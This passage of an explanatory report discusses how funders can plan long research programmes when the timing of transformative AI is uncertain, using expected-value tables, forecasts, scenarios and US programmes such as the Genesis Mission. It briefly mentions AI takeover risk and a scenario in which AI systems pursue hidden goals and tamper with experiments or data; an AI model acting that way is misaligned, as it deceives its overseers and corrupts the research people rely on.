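To see when staging is worth these costs, compare two versions of the same programme. The committed version signs fifteen-year contracts and builds one large facility around a fixed method. The staged version starts with general-purpose laboratories and data collection, and chooses its later methods at each review. The values are invented:

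| | If the transition comes early | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fully committed | 20 | 100 |
| Staged | 80 | 85 |

If p is the chance of an early transition, the committed programme is worth 20p + 100(1 − p) and the staged one is worth 80p + 85(1 − p). The staged programme is worth 60 more if the transition comes early and 15 less if it comes late. The two are equally good when 60p = 15(1 − p), or p = 20%, and the staged one is better when p is higher.

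If "early" means by the end of 2036, the three forecasts give these expected values:

| Forecast | Chance of an early transition | Fully committed | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 15% | 88 | 84 |
| Ord | 46% | 63 | 83 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 76% | 39 | 81 |

Staging the programme loses about four points if the expert panel's forecast is right, while committing fully loses 42 points if Kokotajlo's is right. For a funder weighing only these two forecasts, full commitment is the better choice only if the panel's gets more than about 92% of the weight.

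The result depends on how much staging harms the programme. If constant reviews drove away so many good people that the staged programme was worth only 60 in a late transition, the break-even chance would rise to 40%.

Some flexibility isn't worth paying for. Suppose a laboratory can buy computers for £10 million that will last five years, or rent them for £3 million a year. Renting saves £4 million if the laboratory stops needing them after two years, but costs £5 million more if it needs them for all five. It should rent only if the chance of needing them for only two years is above 56%.

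Reviews also have to be frequent. METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow about 100,000-fold between reviews held every five years. A brief check each year and a full review every two or three years seems a sensible compromise.

Before each stage starts, planners should write down which findings would change the plan, because otherwise the people running a programme can nearly always find a reason to continue. For example, planners could agree that if a general-purpose AI predicts their test results as well as their own model of protein behaviour does, they will stop training their own model and spend the money on more measurements.

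### Which results will keep their value?

If AI greatly lowers the cost of analysis, the inputs to that analysis, most clearly measurements, should become more valuable. In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a programme to improve existing scientific datasets, many of which could be used to answer questions their creators never asked. AI can find patterns in these datasets that people have missed, but many are hard to obtain, are incompatible with one another or aren't in a form that automated systems can use.

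Some measurements will keep their value longer than others. Nobody can go back in 2040 to measure the insects in a field in 2027, so a record of them will stay useful. A measurement that anyone could repeat later may lose most of its value as methods improve. The first human genome took more than a decade and billions of dollars to sequence, but a laboratory can now sequence one in days for less than a thousand dollars. A programme that can store samples may therefore do better to collect many now and postpone the expensive tests. The samples will stay useful only if they don't degrade, if good records accompany them and if the donors have agreed to future uses.

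Instruments and laboratories take years to build, however quickly AI can design them. A telescope or a well-equipped biology laboratory can serve many questions, including ones that AI suggests later. Equipment built around one method, such as a robot line that can run only one kind of test, is riskier. Spare floor space and power, along with standard connections, make a building easier to adapt.

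Trial capacity, meaning the hospitals, staff, volunteers and regulators needed to test treatments, could become much more valuable. Suppose a country's researchers find 10 drugs a year that are worth testing and its hospitals can test 20, so a new trial centre would add nothing. If AI raises the number of drugs worth testing to 100, every new centre would be full as soon as it opened. Trial capacity would lose value only if simulations could replace most human testing, which regulators would be slow to accept.

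The value of training people is harder to judge. Someone who can spot a contaminated sample, run a difficult experiment or tell whether a question matters should remain useful for as long as people supervise research. Expertise in one software package may be worth little by the time a student graduates, so it is safer to teach people how to switch methods as well as how to use today's. Because training takes time, it does less good if the transition comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2040.

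The outputs most likely to lose value are those that better AI could reproduce in days from the same information:

- **Analysis software.** Future AI could rewrite it, although the tests that show whether it works would still be useful.
- **Specialised AI models.** A general model may overtake them, but the data used to train them would remain.
- **Literature reviews and routine analyses.** AI could redo them with newer evidence.
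- **Proofs of well-known conjectures.** AI may find them first, as it did with hundreds of open problems in 2026.

These outputs can still be worth producing if people will use them soon, but a programme shouldn't count on them being valuable in fifteen years.

### Should plans give extra weight to an early transition?

A programme might reasonably prepare for an early transition more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for one. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for this case. He is less sure that people already working on making the transition go well should do more, since many of them concentrate so heavily on the next few years that they may be betting on early dates.

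Ord's case for long projects rests on how much they can grow. In 2009, he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it had done thousands of times as much good as he could have done by donating alone. Hardly anyone had heard of AI governance ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked in hindsight, so they show how large the gains can be but are little evidence of how often projects achieve them.

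Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separates the probability of each date from its "leverage", which is how much good someone's work would do if that date were right.

The usual argument for planning around the early date is that few people are preparing for it and that the risk of AI seizing control is higher. But a later date gives people time to learn more and build resources. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would have about two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027.

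Preventing a takeover by AI also does more good if the future that follows is a good one. Two researchers estimated how good it would be by multiplying four probabilities: that power doesn't end up with a handful of people, that no other catastrophe occurs, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they reason and cooperate well. One researcher's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. That researcher's estimate for 2035 was 0.27, or 29% higher, and the other researcher's was 54% higher than for 2027.

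On these figures, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of a takeover by at least 29–54% more in that year than in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably could. Funders probably couldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train people or start organisations. Forethought favours focusing on dates at least ten years away for work on making the future better once a takeover has been avoided.

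The estimates are fragile. Both researchers had expected the future to look best on late timelines, and they say they might have favoured early timelines if they had made their estimates on another day. The distinction between researchers and funders is more convincing than the percentages because it depends on how long it takes to hire and train people.

Some accept Ord's wide range of dates but still think most people should focus on early scenarios. They argue that these scenarios are neglected and dangerous, and that preparing for them usually does little harm if the transition comes late. Forethought partly agrees, because researchers who prepare for an early date can move on to other problems if it passes. Critics reply that the belief that AI is coming soon has helped AI companies justify racing to build it.

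Much of this dispute is about when the transition will come. Suppose work aimed at a transition by 2030 would do three times as much good, if the transition came by then, as other work would do if it came later. Ord's forecast gives a transition by 2030 about a 20% chance, so work aimed at it should get (3 × 0.2) ÷ (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 43%, of the weight. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives it a 50% chance, which raises the share to 75%. People who agree about leverage can therefore disagree about where most of the effort should go.

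The argument for extra weight also applies only to work that matters more if the transition comes early, such as AI safety or protection against engineered diseases. Most research matters less in that case. A malaria programme, for example, does less good if powerful AI soon finds a better treatment. Suppose its results are worth 20 in an early transition and 100 in a late one. Using Ord's 46% chance of an early transition, about 85% of the programme's expected value comes from the late one. Its planners should mostly design it for a late transition, but make sure its data and trial sites would still be useful in an early one.

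### Testing a plan against scenarios

Planners can use forecasts to judge how likely a transition is, and scenarios to work out what else would change. GO-Science built its five scenarios for 2030 from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. It suggests asking what each scenario would mean for one's own area. The table does this for a hypothetical fifteen-year British programme to develop antibiotics.

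| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | What the programme would need |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, and a market correction in 2028 reduces business investment | Enough public money to continue if companies withdraw |
| Open Frontier | Cheap open models spread, conflict limits the supply of chips, and cyberattacks increase | Offline copies of its data, and methods that run on cheaper models |
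| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but computing power is scarce | A rule for deciding which work gets computing time |
| Transformation Economy | Two US companies dominate, unemployment rises and tax revenue falls | Protection against budget cuts, and paid posts for beginners whom employers no longer hire |
| Take-Off | Decades of discoveries arrive within years, and AI systems pursue hidden goals | Room to test many more drugs, and independent checks on experiments designed by AI |

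In both Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, the programme could run out of money even though its research was still useful. A plan based only on how fast AI improves would miss this risk. The exercise also helps to find measures that are useful in several scenarios, such as keeping offline copies of data, which would help after a cyberattack, a dispute with a supplier or tampering by an AI system.

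GO-Science attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves out any action by the UK government, so planners can use them to find weaknesses in their plans but not to calculate expected values. Some details are also out of date. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030, but by 2026 AI was already settling famous mathematical problems.

The scenarios stop at 2030, with brief outlooks to 2040. In one outlook, a sudden breakthrough in a new kind of AI might catch institutions off guard after a slowdown. A funder in the Slow Burn scenario in 2030 should therefore be careful about cancelling its preparations for fast progress.

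Planners can test a programme's review rules against the five scenarios that Özcan and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it, and each has more than one ending. In "The Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026, and one company makes a last attempt at further progress with a huge training run. In one ending the run fails, AI shares crash, and people find steady, practical uses for the AI they have. In the other the run succeeds in 2027, powerful models soon spread freely, and automated cyberattacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

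Progress didn't level off in 2026, so the scenario's dates are wrong, but it is still a useful test of a review rule. In the scenario, a committee meeting in early 2027 would see two years of disappointment and might cancel all work designed for better AI, a decision it could regret months later. A good review rule would cut spending on that work but keep the laboratory open and retain some of the team, so that the programme could expand again.

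In the "Big AI" scenario, a few companies come to control the AI that everyone depends on. Planners can use it to ask whether the programme could continue for six months if its main AI supplier cut off access or tripled its prices. A loss of access is plausible, since Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Ord argues that a plan for 2035 shouldn't depend on today's companies or technologies, because large language models didn't exist nine years ago.

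### How real programmes compare

The US Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, the largest programme built around AI for science. According to McKenzie (2025), the department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within ten years, which requires growth of about 7% a year. This goal assumes that AI will greatly speed up research, but by far less than the century of progress in a decade that some forecasters expect.

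*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), a presidential order, calls for a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and specialised models. It gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department must update the list and report on results every year. These requirements give the government points at which to review the mission, but the order doesn't specify any result that would lead it to stop the mission or change its approach.

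The Genesis Mission funds projects in phases. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 new Phase II projects that share $159 million, about $13 million each. These awards bring the first year's total to 297 projects. One project will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, which should be useful whichever AI model is trained on it. Another will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion device, but better simulation methods could replace that copy sooner. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports a further $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship.

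*Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is already using AI agents across its national laboratories. But Darío Gil, who runs the department's Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that preparing existing datasets for AI still required a huge effort. That work is a good investment when the pace of AI progress is uncertain, because it would help both today's models and much better ones.

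Some of the Genesis Mission's funding may come at the expense of other research. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes that Gil, the mission's chief, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If AI disappoints, the loss will include the other research that the money would have supported.

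*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) describes how NSF is diversifying its funding through a "portfolio approach" that matches the length and type of funding to the work. Some researchers will be able to request awards of five years or longer. Others can get short grants quickly with an application of only a few pages. NSF will also offer prizes, payments for reaching agreed milestones, and X-Labs, which are temporary organisations that each pursue one defined goal.

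Stone expects AI to speed up discovery, but most of these changes would make sense at almost any rate of AI progress. The most useful one for an uncertain future may be a promise that NSF will never prescribe the method when it sets a goal. A team that has promised a result can then switch to better AI halfway through without renegotiating its grant. Milestones and the end dates of X-Labs provide natural review points. A five-year award gives researchers security but provides fewer of these points.

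Flexible funding also requires people to trust whoever makes the decisions. Kovac reports that thousands of scientists have criticised a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. NSF's plans also faced opposition in Congress, as the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026) showed the day after Stone's letter. If researchers suspect a review is political, they may avoid ambitious projects or leave.

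*The Launch Sequence* is a collection of proposals that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, began publishing in 2025. It assumes that AI will advance quickly and that companies won't build everything society needs to benefit from it safely. One proposal would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of vulnerable software in a safer programming language by 2030. Another would measure a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to help AI design antibiotics. The projects are independent, so a funder could review or stop one without affecting the rest. But separate projects don't provide the lasting laboratories and careers that a twenty-year programme can.

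The 2014 plan for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) BRAIN Initiative gave the first five years mainly to developing new tools for studying the brain and the next five mainly to using them. It didn't account for AI that could do research itself. At about the halfway point, a second group of scientists reviewed progress and revised the priorities.

Although its planners didn't foresee today's AI, the initiative has benefited from it. In 2024, scientists it helped fund published a map of all 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. AI traced the neurons in microscope images that another team had taken years earlier, and people corrected its mistakes. The images became more valuable as AI improved.

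If AI progress differs from what their planners expected, the four programmes would probably lose different things:

| Programme | If AI advances much faster | If AI progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Specialised models and agents become outdated | Much of the spending on AI brings little benefit, and other research has gone without the money |
| NSF's changes | Some five-year awards pay for questions that AI has already answered | Very little, since better datasets and varied grants would still help |
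| *The Launch Sequence* | Some projects finish too late, or AI companies do the work anyway | Projects that rely on better AI, such as rewriting software, achieve less |
| BRAIN Initiative | Analysis software and some planned studies become outdated | Large brain maps take longer to analyse |

All four also depend on politics. Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's budget from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024, for reasons unrelated to AI. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", but Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the office that handles the department's AI and quantum work. A programme can survive a cut to its computing budget by buying less that year, but if a ten-year health study loses its funding in year six, the missing measurements can't be collected later. Funders should therefore set aside enough at the start to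 finish the few parts that can't be interrupted, and release the rest in stages.
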